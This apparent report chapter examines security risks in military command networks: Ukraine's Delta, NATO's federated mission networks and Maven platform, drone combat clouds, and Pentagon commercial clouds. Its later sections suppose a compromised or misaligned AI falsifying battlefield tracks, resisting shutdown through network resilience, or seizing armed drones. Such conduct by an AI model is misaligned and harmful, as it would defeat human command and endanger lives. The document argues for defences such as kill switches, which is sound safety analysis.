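Someone who stole a duty officer's account could therefore send false targets to the drone teams nearby, and someone who controlled Delta's central software could send them along the whole front. A pilot steering a small attack drone watches through its camera and may see that the "Russian howitzer" is a Ukrainian truck. That is an independent check, though it is weaker at night, under jamming, or when the target is a muddy figure at the edge of a wood. Howitzer crews normally cannot see their target, so if Delta starts sending them targets as fast as it does drone pilots, there will be one fewer person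 who might notice a false one.

Delta now has an AI assistant, open to every user, that explains how to use the software and draws only on designated sources, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*. It has little bearing on the risk of an AI commanding military networks. A newer assistant, SPECTR, is more relevant because it links into Delta and other software and answers questions about the battlefield. In August 2026 the ministry's AI chief said that commanders would soon test it when planning attacks. In that role, it would be able to make recommendations using data from more than one system.

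### Copies for allies

Delta can already exchange data with many foreign systems. In 2023 it proved compatible with 15 of them from 10 countries, and showed that it could use Link 16, the NATO data link that F-16 fighters carry. At a NATO exercise in 2024 it passed tests of data exchange with other nations' systems and sent information to Topaz, the Polish fire-control system for the Krab howitzers that Ukraine uses. These tests showed that the systems could share a picture of the battlefield, but not that one country's headquarters could give orders to another's guns.

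Some allies now want to use Delta itself. The German army tested it in October 2026, as Safronov (2026) reported in *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System*. On November 24 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026) that Germany had signed a letter of intent to use Delta and help develop it, but would not have access to Ukraine's combat data. A stolen German password should therefore reveal nothing about Ukrainian positions.

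Ukraine plans to share Delta's source code with partner countries, send them continuing updates and accept improvements in return, according to Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer of the team that builds it (Allison, 2026, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*). More programmers would then be looking for flaws, and a fix made in Ukraine could reach partner countries quickly. But a flaw that they all missed would exist in every copy, as with the US Army's common data layer, and here the copies would be spread across several armies. Ukraine intends to open the system to its own companies first and test its security before sharing it abroad. Zahriichuk expects the first foreign users to try Delta out rather than rely on it in operations, which would give them time to decide whether to inspect each update before installing it.

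## NATO's shared mission networks

Germany may soon run a copy of Ukraine's software, but NATO's members have mostly tried to share data without adopting one another's systems. Under Federated Mission Networking (FMN), each country keeps its own network and connects it to the others for a particular mission, using standards they all agreed in advance. Since 2025 NATO has also had a central platform, a version of Palantir's Maven, for its own headquarters. An intruder would have to get past far more security barriers to move through a federation than through a central platform.

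### From Afghanistan to a standing agreement

NATO took command of the international force in Afghanistan in 2003. For years the larger contingents planned on their own secret networks, which their allies couldn't use, so an officer working with several contingents might need several computers. In 2010 NATO and its partners joined these systems in the Afghanistan Mission Network. NATO's secret network formed the core, and the United States, Britain and others connected their national networks to it. The members put shared data at a single classification level that all of them could read, and the Americans moved much of their daily work in Afghanistan off their national secret network.

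Coalition members took seven years to connect their networks during a war. NATO set up Federated Mission Networking (FMN) so that the next coalition could connect sooner. The encyclopedia entry *Federated Mission Networking* dates the initiative to 2015 and counts 40 members: the 32 NATO countries, seven others and NATO's own command structure.

Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is a set of agreements under which members build a separate network for each mission. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023), members agree on what they need to share, and they align their procedures and standardize their technical solutions. The agreements cover each network from planning to termination. When members shut a network down, an intruder hiding in it loses that foothold.

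That benefit is shrinking as armed forces prepare for a war that could start with little warning. US forces share data with allies through mission partner environments, the American equivalent of mission networks, and several combatant commands have built their own. These environments must align with FMN, according to the military communications association AFCEA. It quotes an American communications chief who expects to combine them eventually with a single environment for the whole force, so that partners can connect "on day one". A permanent network would be ready when fighting started, but it would also give an intruder years to explore it beforehand.

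### Spirals and how a country joins

FMN's members issue their standards in numbered editions called spirals. Each spiral specifies the message formats, security protocols and procedures that a compliant system must use for services ranging from chat to maps. In June 2026, NRDC-GR, a NATO corps headquarters in Greece, tested its systems against Spiral 5 (NRDC-GR, 2026). The communications chief quoted by AFCEA said operations connected with Ukraine began with specifications from Spiral 2 or 3.

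Armies take years to replace radios and servers, so they will often be on different spirals. Because a mission network has to use versions that all its members can run, one partner's old equipment may limit both security and features for everyone. But leaving that partner out can weaken command. In a requirements document for its deployable communications, NATO (2025) warns that failure to meet the spirals reduces its ability to command the forces assigned to it.

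A country first joins FMN and then joins individual missions. Ukraine completed the first step when the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, approved its application, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has become a full-fledged participant in the Federated Mission Networking initiative*. For each mission, a document called the Joining, Membership and Exit Instructions sets out what a member must do to connect, stay connected and leave.

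Members bring different equipment. A country with a capable signals corps can connect a complete network of its own. Another may attach an extension that relies on an ally's central services, and a third may send only officers, who work at an ally's terminals. The third country's officers could still endanger the mission, but its servers can't, however poorly maintained, because they aren't connected to the mission network.

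### What a gateway checks

Suppose a Polish drone crew finds the truck with the missile launcher and a Dutch battery is close enough to hit it. The crew's report starts on a Polish network and has to pass through a gateway to reach the mission network. The gateway is a set of computers that controls traffic at the edge of the Polish network. The report carries a label that gives its classification and the countries or missions allowed to receive it. NATO has one standard for writing such labels and another for binding them to the data, so that a gateway can detect a swapped label.

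The Polish gateway compares the label with its rules, checks that the message is in an approved format and scans it for malicious code, then forwards or blocks it. The Dutch can run their own checks when the message arrives. If Poland considers the drone's video too sensitive to share, the gateway may send only the coordinates. This protects the video but leaves the Dutch gunners with nothing to check the coordinates against.

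A gateway can check whether a message has permission to cross, but not whether it is true. An intruder who controlled the Polish crew's computer could report a false sighting in the correct format with a genuine label, and both gateways would probably pass it. The gateways would be much better at stopping the intruder from crossing too, because a link that accepts only target reports in a fixed format offers few ways to log in to a Dutch server. Gateways can therefore keep much of the separation that incompatible systems used to provide.

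### Testing the connections at CWIX

NATO tests whether these systems work together at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), held yearly in Bydgoszcz, Poland. In a simple test, one team sends a message, such as the position of a friendly unit, and another team checks whether it appears correctly on its own system. The 2026 exercise ran from June 8 to 26 and was the largest so far, according to the NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). The organizer, NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), counted more than 4,000 participants from 46 countries.

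The other totals are less certain. Polskie Radio's *NATO's largest interoperability exercise wraps up in Poland with 40,000 system tests* (2026) gives more than 500 systems and 40,000 tests. The Latvian telecoms company LMT (2026), which took part, gives more than 600 systems and 30,000 tests, and the Army of North Macedonia (2026) gives 25,000 tests. Polskie Radio published its figure before the exercise ended, so it may include tests that teams had only planned. In 2025, 40 countries ran more than 25,000 tests on over 570 systems, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025). More countries took part in 2026, but it isn't clear that they tested much more.

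NATO relies on common standards because it has so many systems to connect. If every pair among 500 systems needed its own translator, programmers would have to write about 125,000 translators. With a common standard, each system only has to follow that standard.

CWIX is stronger evidence that the systems can connect than that they can do so safely. The exercise covers some security, since LMT tested cybersecurity tools there, but the published totals count the tests teams ran, not how many systems would reject hostile data. The 2025 exercise also included AI tools and an "Innovation Sandbox" where start-ups connected products still in development, according to the NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise* (2025). An exercise is the right place to find flaws like those in the US Army's prototype, if teams test for them.

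### NATO buys a central platform

NATO completed its purchase of Maven on March 25, 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by the NCIA, NATO's communications agency. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that the allies agreed to buy it without competing bids and that the process took only six months. NATO bought it for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Mons, Belgium.

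By March 2026 the joint headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands had NATO's Maven Smart System, and the one in Norfolk, Virginia, expected it that spring, according to Janes (2026). The system reached full technical operational capability on June 22, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board has also accredited it for the alliance's classified network, and SHAPE expects all its subordinate headquarters to get it.

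NATO staff use Palantir's Maven system to track Russian troops, analyze intelligence and plan operations, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven also automated the script and the simulated enemy's responses. That should save planners a lot of work. But if the same platform plays the enemy and advises the commander, the exercise may never produce a situation that the software handles badly.

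Arnel David, the American colonel who directs NATO's Maven team, argued for a central platform in a speech reported by AFCEA (2026). If you point AI at only one system, he said, "you're not getting a whole picture." He is right, but a central platform also puts an AI where NATO's systems connect. Under FMN, a false report from one country reaches the others as that country's report, and each can decide what to do with it. A fault in Maven's code could alter reports from every country at once, after they had passed through all the gateways.

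NATO has avoided the Pentagon's long dependence on a single language model. SHAPE says its platform supports any AI model, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta, but it doesn't say that staff use one to check the other.

### Allies that bought Maven and allies that declined

When NATO made its purchase, a SHAPE representative told Rozouvan that Maven was already in use in nine member countries. Britain has since signed another contract with Palantir, worth £240.6 million and running from April 2026 to March 2029. The UK Ministry of Defence's notice requires software that works with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies, though it doesn't name Maven.

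Poland signed its contract on November 27, 2026, and will call its version Saturn. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system* (2026), citing a defense ministry publisher, reports that compatibility with NATO's headquarters was one of the criteria and that Polish intelligence agencies checked the product before the purchase. Earlier that month, protesters had marched to the presidential palace to demand an independent, public audit. Świerczyński wrote in *Czar czy czort?* (2026) that the Polish army had been trying to build such a system itself but could not have caught up with Palantir within a few years.

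France and Germany have declined to buy Maven. They plan to examine a European alternative that would start from Arcadia, a French AI command platform, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. The German armed forces have also excluded Palantir from their cloud procurement. A senior NATO commander told Politico that no real European alternative to Maven existed.

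A country that declines to buy Maven still encounters it through NATO. A French general, SHAPE's vice chief of staff, received the letter confirming that NATO's Maven met its requirements, and a German general commands the center that used it in Steadfast Deterrence. French and German units assigned to a NATO operation would take direction from headquarters that plan with Maven. But if France keeps its own software and intelligence, French officers will have something to compare NATO's picture with. A Polish officer comparing Saturn with NATO's Maven, however, might be looking at two systems that make the same mistake.

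Europeans have worried more about losing access to American software than about someone misusing it. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made interceptor drones harder to use. Kyiv blamed Washington, Elon Musk said the US military decided the limits, and President Trump denied responsibility (Fox and Lion, *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink*, 2026). Palantir then assured Europeans that NATO's Maven had no "kill switch" (Gray, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, 2026). Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, said neither the company nor the American government could turn it off.

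Poland got a similar but more concrete assurance. Its defense minister said that all "keys, servers, and information" would remain the exclusive property of the Polish armed forces, according to The News International's *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (2026). Owning the servers should make it hard for a foreign government to cut Poland off or read its data. It protects much less against a flaw or hidden function in the code, which Poland would install on those servers itself. Palantir presumably also supplies updates, and a bad update could change what the software does without turning it off.

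NATO needs its own kill switch. If staff at SHAPE found that Maven was compromised or misaligned, they would have to disconnect it quickly and keep working without it.

### Whether every partner adds a way in

A network with more members presumably has more ways in. If each of the 40 members of Federated Mission Networking (FMN) had a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, a made-up figure, and breaches were independent, the chance of at least one member being breached would be about 55 percent. The harm to the other members would depend on what the breached member could see and do on the network.

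Spies and hackers have obtained allied secrets through a single country. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold secrets to Russia from 2007 until police arrested him in January 2012. He had access to Stone Ghost, a network on which Canada shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and he carried material out of his office on a USB stick. His login was genuine, so a gateway would have had no basis for blocking him.

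In September 2022 the newspaper Diário de Notícias reported that hackers had stolen hundreds of classified NATO documents from Portugal's general staff and put them up for sale. According to the paper, American intelligence found the documents online and told the Portuguese government, which had not known about the theft. The secrecy of what NATO shared with Portugal depended on Portugal's own security, whether or not the hackers ever accessed a shared network.

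So the claim holds for the power to see data. Both cases also show that much of the danger comes from sharing secrets at all. An alliance that sent its documents by courier would still have to trust every member's clerks. Networks increase the danger mainly because one person can search and copy far more than they could carry on paper. Labels and access limits can reduce how much one person can search and copy.

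Neither case involved changing what allies saw or giving orders to their forces, and no well-known case exists of an intruder using one country's access to do either. This is only mildly reassuring, because spies have had many years of practice at stealing NATO documents, while the software that could turn a false report into a quick strike is new.

### Whether national command protects

Governments that assign forces to NATO keep full command of them and give NATO commanders limited authority for an agreed purpose. In June 1999 the American general Wesley Clark, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told the British general Mike Jackson to block the runway at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where Russian troops had just arrived. Jackson refused because he feared a fight with Russia, and the British government backed him. If someone took control of the software at the supreme commander's headquarters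 (SHAPE) and forged a reckless order in the commander's name, many governments might likewise refuse to let their forces carry it out.

Nearly all of NATO's aircraft, ships and brigades also belong to its member countries, so the orders SHAPE's staff prepare normally go to a national headquarters, where an officer of that country passes them on. The table shows how far each power extends across a gateway between two countries' networks and inside NATO's Maven.

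| Power | Across a gateway | Inside NATO's Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing data | Yes, where the label allows it | Yes, where the user's role allows it |
| Changing data | Mostly a country's own reports, which then appear on its allies' maps | Probably, for users with permission |
| Recommending an action | Yes, as plans and proposed targets | Yes |
| Tasking | In a few agreed cases | No public sign of direct orders to national units |

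In practice, members of a federated network can see shared information, make recommendations to each other and change part of what the others see, but they mostly cannot task each other's forces. Federation therefore protects well against a direct takeover. An intruder who broke into the Portuguese general staff's systems could not command Polish tanks, and one who controlled Maven at SHAPE would still have to persuade national officers to act.

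But national officers can refuse an order only if they recognize that it is wrong. Jackson could see for himself that the Russians were at the airport, but a brigade commander from a small country without spy satellites may have to rely on NATO's picture of the battlefield. Federation therefore protects best when several members collect their own intelligence and are willing to disagree with SHAPE about what it shows.

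Orders and requests for fire already cross national borders within NATO when time is short. NATO's air operations centers can order a member's fighters into the air to meet an unidentified aircraft, because the pilots have only minutes to reach it. Several armies, including those of the United States, Germany and France, have linked their artillery computers so that one country's observer can request fire from another's guns, though the battery's own headquarters can still decline.

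Military planners want closer integration. A multinational study of command and control by MCDC, a group of countries that develops military concepts together, urges its members to follow FMN's spirals and lists "integrated multinational targeting and fires" among the hoped-for results. If the Dutch battery has to ask The Hague about every truck that a Polish drone finds, the truck will usually be gone before the answer comes. The Dutch could save that time by approving certain kinds of targets in advance, but then a false Polish report of such a target might be enough to make Dutch guns fire.

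## Combat clouds for sixth-generation aircraft

The US Air Force's two stealth fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, cannot exchange data over their stealthy radio links, although Lockheed Martin built both aircraft. Each link sends narrow beams between fighters of the same type, so an enemy listening from elsewhere is unlikely to pick them up. The two links use different signal formats, so an F-35 can't read what an F-22 sends. NATO's Link 16 doesn't solve the problem, because it broadcasts in all directions and can reveal the transmitting aircraft's position.

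Engineers have worked around this with gateways that translate between the two links. In 2021 Lockheed Martin put one on a U-2 spy plane and used it to pass data between an F-22 and five F-35s in flight. But an enemy who shot down the U-2 would have cut this connection, and an intruder in the gateway's software could have altered the data passing through it.

A combat cloud is a network through which aircraft, drones, ships and ground units share data and computing power during battle. Today's data links mostly carry fixed kinds of messages among participants chosen before takeoff. In a cloud, software would send data by any open path to whichever aircraft needed it, and one aircraft could use another's computers. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who popularized the term, imagined a network that would form and repair itself. Several countries are planning clouds for "sixth-generation"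 fighters, which will fly with drones. The label loosely refers to the successors to the F-22 and F-35.

### One aircraft's sensor, another's missile

A drone flying 100 kilometers ahead of a crewed fighter might detect an enemy aircraft. The drone's software would then create a track, a record of the aircraft's position, speed and likely identity, with a time stamp and a margin of error. The time stamp matters because a jet can move 300 meters in a second. If another drone detects the same jet from a different angle, the cloud's software can combine the two tracks into a more precise one.

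The software then looks for armed aircraft within range and suggests one, perhaps the fighter at the back. The fighter's pilot approves the shot. The missile heads for the jet's predicted position, and the cloud relays updates from the drone to correct its course until the missile's own seeker can find the target. Because the fighter keeps its radar off throughout, the enemy gets little warning of where the missile came from.

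The US military has already done this with particular pairs of systems. In a test in New Mexico in September 2016, a Marine Corps F-35 detected a target drone over the horizon from a Navy missile launcher. The fighter sent the track through a ground station to the launcher's combat system, and a missile destroyed the drone. Engineers had connected the fighter to the launcher beforehand, whereas a combat cloud would let any suitable sensor and weapon work together, including pairs nobody had thought of before the battle.

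A pilot in a fight has no time to fly drones by remote control. The pilot would instead give each drone a job, such as searching the airspace to the north, and the drone's software would choose a route, keep clear of other aircraft and report what it found. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone. The pilot commanded only one drone, and neither aircraft was under fire.

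### What is left of FCAS

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was to combine a Franco-German-Spanish fighter with drones and a classified combat cloud, at a cost of about €100 billion. On June 8, 2026, German officials said that President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had agreed to drop the fighter, Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*.

The two main companies, Airbus for Germany and Spain and Dassault for France, had spent years fighting over who would lead and who would own the technology (Sprenger, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, 2026). Two mediators failed to settle the dispute in the spring. Dassault's chief executive kept insisting that his company could build the aircraft alone and did not want it "co-managed" (AFP, *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, 2026). The governments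 also wanted different aircraft. Merz said Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and he openly doubted whether it needed a new crewed fighter at all.

The FCAS fighter has ended, but a German official told AFP that the "actual core of FCAS" was the "nervous system" linking aircraft and drones, and that this would continue as a European project. Rinke's source described keeping the FCAS name for the remaining parts as a way to save face. Continued funding would be better evidence of the project's survival than the name, and the existing contracts run out this year.

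Something similar may be happening with tanks. According to Tran (2026) in *After the Fighter, the Tank*, France's chief of defense staff told parliament in October that Germany had withdrawn from a joint tank project, and there was talk of a land combat cloud instead. But both countries' defense ministers said the next day that the tank was going ahead.

France now plans an upgraded Rafale fighter and a national successor. Germany's defense minister, Boris Pistorius, wants to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join the British-led GCAP program or start a new European project (Linnemann, 2026, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*). A paper from his ministry reportedly recommends a new project with Sweden and Spain (Linnemann, 2026, *Schweden oder Briten*). An aircraft developed with Sweden would not be ready until the early 2040s.

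So France and Germany may end up with different aircraft on a shared network. The differences would preserve some accidental protection against shared flaws, but they would not stop a false track or order from spreading over the network. A false order could do more harm if French pilots could task German drones, and the governments could build a useful cloud without allowing that.

### GCAP and the American programs

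Britain, Italy and Japan are still building a fighter together under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) and want it in service in 2035. In July 2026 they awarded a £4.6 billion development contract (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). Britain had found its share of the funding only on the day the program's cash was due to run out (Kington, 2026, *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*). Edgewing, the joint venture designing the jet, opened the first of three engineering sites in October (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*).

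Germany's possible entry has already caused friction. The Financial Times reported in November that Italy's defense minister opposed giving Germany an equal role and preferred observer status. The Italian government replied that it supported German participation and saw observer status as a first step toward full membership. Linnemann doubts the denial. An observer has no part in the design, so Germany would have little say over who could task aircraft through the jet's network.

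Boeing is developing the American fighter, the F-47. In September 2025 the Air Force's chief of staff said that the company had begun building the first one and that it should fly in 2028. The drones meant to accompany it, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), are further along. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril both flew in 2025. *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the Air Force cleared its first CCA for production in June 2026. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the first of Anduril's drones to be built in Ohio left the production line by the end of July.

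The nearest American equivalent to the FCAS cloud is the Department of the Air Force's battle network, which connects sensors, weapons and supply systems from about 50 programs. The service describes it in Blumenstein (2025), *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*. Its airborne part, Phalanx Griffon, was still in development in September 2025. Major General Luke Cropsey, who leads the effort, said his engineers were trying to work out how to build an internet-style network "that flies through the air" and then put it on a jet. His organization has also taken charge of the Joint Fires Network, the Pacific targeting project, which is supposed to pass targets and fire-control data directly between machines.

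| Program | What has flown | What is planned |
|---|---|---|
| FCAS | No fighter; Airbus has flown drone-teaming trials with stand-in aircraft | A shared cloud, without a joint fighter |
| GCAP | No fighter | A British demonstrator in 2027 and service in 2035 |
| F-47 | Experimental forerunners | First flight in 2028 |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Both companies' prototypes | Regular service alongside crewed fighters |
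| US Air Force battle network | Gateways between existing links | A common airborne network |

Drones are in production and gateways connect old data links, but no full combat cloud is working yet for an intruder to compromise. Designers still have time to decide what commands each node can give, and this is easier to do now than after three or four air forces have bought the equipment.

### Who tasks the drone

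A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) will get its instructions from several people. Ground staff load a mission before takeoff, including where the drone may fly and what it may attack. The pilot of a nearby fighter assigns it jobs in the air, and a battle manager on the ground or in a radar aircraft might reassign it. The drone's software decides whatever they leave open. American officials have repeatedly said that a human will authorize any use of weapons, so the software would be allowed to move the aircraft but not to fire without that approval.

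These nodes differ greatly in how much of the force they can reach. An early Air Force planning figure was 1,000 drones, two for each of 500 fighters. Under that plan, an intruder who took over one fighter's systems could task two drones, or 0.2 percent of the fleet. An intruder who took over a ground node that loaded missions for 50 fighters could reach 100 drones, or 10 percent. Whoever controlled the mission software on every drone could reach all 1,000 without impersonating anyone. Concentrating defenses on the pilot's link would therefore protect the fewest drones.

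Whether one program will run on every drone depends partly on a common standard. The Air Force owns a reference design for CCA software that separates the flight software, which keeps the drone in the air, from the mission software, which determines what it does there. Any company can write mission software to the standard, and the Air Force can load it on either drone. In June it hired six other companies to compete on this software, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026).

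The standard lets one corrupted update reach aircraft from both manufacturers if both run the same company's program. An intruder might also exploit a flaw in the standard, such as not requiring the receiver to verify a certain message, and every company that followed the standard would have built in the same flaw.

But the same standard could limit the damage. If the Air Force discovers a flaw in one company's program, it can replace it with another's instead of grounding the drones for a year. It could also keep several programs in service. With six programs spread evenly across 1,000 drones, a flaw in one would affect about 167. Commanders would lose that protection if they installed the best program on every drone.

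Separating flight software from mission software offers another defense. The flight software could hold limits that the mission software can't change, such as a boundary the drone may not cross or a rule that weapons stay locked without a signed approval from a person. These limits would work against a misaligned program as well as a hacked one. They would have to be simple enough to test thoroughly. The boundary will also be different in every war, so people will need a way to change the limits, and someone would have to protect that process.

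### The pilot as a check

A pilot cannot always serve as a safeguard against false data from the cloud. In the missile shot described earlier, the pilot had switched off the radar and was firing at a target too far away to see. Letting the shooter keep its radar off is one of the cloud's main military benefits, but it leaves the pilot with no evidence except what the cloud supplies. If an intruder in the drone's systems had labeled a friendly jet as hostile, the pilot would still have approved the shot.

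Cutting the pilot off from the network can be worse. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile. British investigators found several causes, including that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Data from a second sensor might have prevented the shootdown.

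A combat cloud should give the shooter evidence from sensors that fail in different ways, and show where each piece came from. A radar track and an infrared image from different suppliers would be hard to falsify together. But a pilot who waits too long for both may be shot down.

AI is also likely to suggest which weapon to use. At a trial in Las Vegas, the Air Force had software propose the best available weapon for each target, a job that air battle managers now do by hand. "Some were viable and some were not," Major General Robert Claude said of the options, according to Blumenstein. He was confident that more careful programming and testing would improve the ratio. An unworkable option in a trial is fairly harmless, because a battle manager will notice, for example, that a bomber lacks the fuel. A compromised or misaligned AI would be more likely to propose workable attacks on the wrong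 target.

### Losing a node and obeying a false one

Designers of combat clouds intend to address the worry about a single point of control by spreading the data and computing across every aircraft, so that no single node is essential. If the enemy destroys a radar aircraft, others take over its work, much as the internet routes traffic around a broken cable. This is a good defense against missiles, and a big improvement on relying on a single U-2 to translate between aircraft.

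A combat cloud can survive the loss of a node because the other aircraft can tell that the node has gone silent. A node that sends false tracks or orders keeps transmitting in the right format, so the others have to work out whether to trust what it sends. Suppose three aircraft report an enemy's position and the cloud averages the three reports. If one aircraft falls silent, the average of the other two is still good. If it instead reports a position 30 kilometers off, the average moves by 10 kilometers, enough to send a missile to the wrong place. Taking the middle value would fix this case, but not one in which two of the three report false positions.

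"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, is a founding paper on the general problem of getting computers to agree when some of them may be faulty. Suppose aircraft A, B and C have to act together, and one of them may be sending false or conflicting messages. A orders B to attack, but C tells B that A's order was to hold. B can't tell whether A sent two different orders or C is misreporting the one it received. A fourth aircraft makes a majority vote possible. If messages carry no signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them may send false or conflicting messages. A network therefore needs seven nodes to tolerate two such members, whereas three nodes that can each do the job are enough if two only go silent.

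A combat cloud should use digital signatures, which reduce the number of nodes needed to tolerate one that lies. If A has to sign its orders in a way nobody can forge, B and C can compare what they received and prove it if A sent two versions. Signatures also show who sent each message, so commanders can remove a lying node once they have found it.

Neither method establishes that an order is good, however. Lamport and his colleagues required the loyal members to agree with each other, and to obey the commander if the commander is loyal. If a treacherous commander sent everyone the same signed order to bomb a friendly airfield, a reliable distributed cloud would deliver it, and the protocol would have worked correctly if all the loyal members bombed the airfield. The other members would also accept a false track from the only drone in a position to see the target, because they would have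 nothing to compare it with.

The formula also depends on how many drones send false information, regardless of why. If all the drones run the same mission software, a flaw or a misaligned goal in it could make them all send false information at once, and adding more of them wouldn't help. Using several of the six companies' programs may therefore matter more than the number of aircraft.

Resilience may even make a compromised or misaligned AI harder to stop. A commander can shut down a central server by disconnecting it, but a network built to keep working when it loses nodes will also keep working when its owners switch some off. The owners would need an off-switch that the cloud's software could not block, probably with its own radio.

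A fighter-sized drone has to land for fuel within hours, and people on the ground refuel it, repair it and load its missiles. An AI that seized every CCA in the air could do terrible damage in one afternoon, but it would need those crews' help to fly them again the next morning. Aircraft are therefore a poor tool for holding a country against its army's will. They are much better suited to the short, decisive strikes a human plotter might want at the start of a coup, when ground crews would have armed the drones for an ordinary mission and wouldn't yet know that anything was wrong.

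## Commercial clouds that host classified military work

Combat clouds are mostly still plans, but armed forces already run a lot of their software on commercial clouds, which are data centers whose owners rent computing power and storage to many customers. When a staff officer clicks on a target, the program that responds may be running on Amazon's or Microsoft's machines, in a building the company maintains. An intruder who controlled those machines might be able to bypass the limits that the military's software sets on its users.

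### How four companies won the work

American government departments used to own and run their servers. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, officials expected the cloud to be more powerful and cheaper, but moving to it meant giving up some control over who maintained the government's computers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, started early, opening a region (a cluster of data centers) for government customers in 2011, one for top secret data in 2014 and one for secret data in 2017.

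The Pentagon first tried to hire a single company. In 2019 it awarded Microsoft a contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion, and Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility toward Amazon had affected the decision. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021. On December 7, 2022, it awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to DISA, the Pentagon's information technology agency. The four companies could compete for up to $9 billion of work with unclassified, secret and top secret data (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). An Amazon executive called the contract key to joint command and control (Levy, in *Amazon Web Services selected for U.S. Department of Defense Joint Warfighting Cloud*).

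Under JWCC, a military office that needs computing power orders it from one or more of the four companies, so the contract does not create a single military cloud. In June 2026 the Navy's cloud office placed orders with all four, according to *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* (Smith, 2026).

Spending is less evenly spread. Amazon has received 55 percent of the roughly $1 billion in orders so far and Microsoft 28 percent, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Google and Oracle share the rest. The chance that two randomly chosen dollars went to the same company is about 40 percent, compared with 25 percent for an even split, so by this measure the four suppliers provide about as much variety as two and a half equal ones. Spending is a rough guide, though, because a cheap targeting program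 may matter more than an expensive payroll system.

The Pentagon is now replacing its JWCC cloud contract. In September 2026 DISA asked for bids, due October 6, on JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, a contract for the largest providers worth up to $21.6 billion over as many as ten years. A companion contract called Premier will cover software, smaller clouds and start-ups, and DISA expects to award it in the third quarter of 2027. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* that the agency wants more suppliers than the current four.

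Premier may add more variety in applications than in the machines that run them. DISA's rules cover cases where one company's software runs on a second company's cloud in a third company's building. A start-up that sells the Pentagon a new planning tool could easily rent its servers from Amazon.

### Security levels and closed regions

DISA assigns data in commercial clouds to "impact levels", which determine who may share the machines and how users connect to them. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), its security guide, defines four. (The numbering skips 1 and 3 because the Pentagon merged them into the others.)

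| Level | What it holds | How military users connect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified data, some of which directly supports operations | The Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, and unclassified national security systems | The Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 6 | Data classified up to Secret | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network |

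Top secret data falls outside these levels, and the intelligence agencies approve the clouds that hold it. Microsoft says its top secret regions are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks.

A level 6 cloud must have its own machines in a building approved for secrets. Its servers, storage and management plane (the software administrators use to run the cloud) may connect only to SIPRNet, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Cleared American citizens operate Microsoft's version, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart. Amazon opened its second Secret region on October 22, 2025 (AWS, 2025). The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the new region would support "critical warfighting IT systems and data", according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025).

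These barriers are deliberate and much stronger than incompatible file formats. A hacker who takes over a company's account on Amazon's public cloud has no path from there to the Secret regions. Separation is weaker inside a level 6 cloud, where the rules let the provider separate military customers from one another, and from other federal agencies, by software alone. A flaw in that software could let an intruder move from one agency's poorly protected program to an Air Force program on the same machine.

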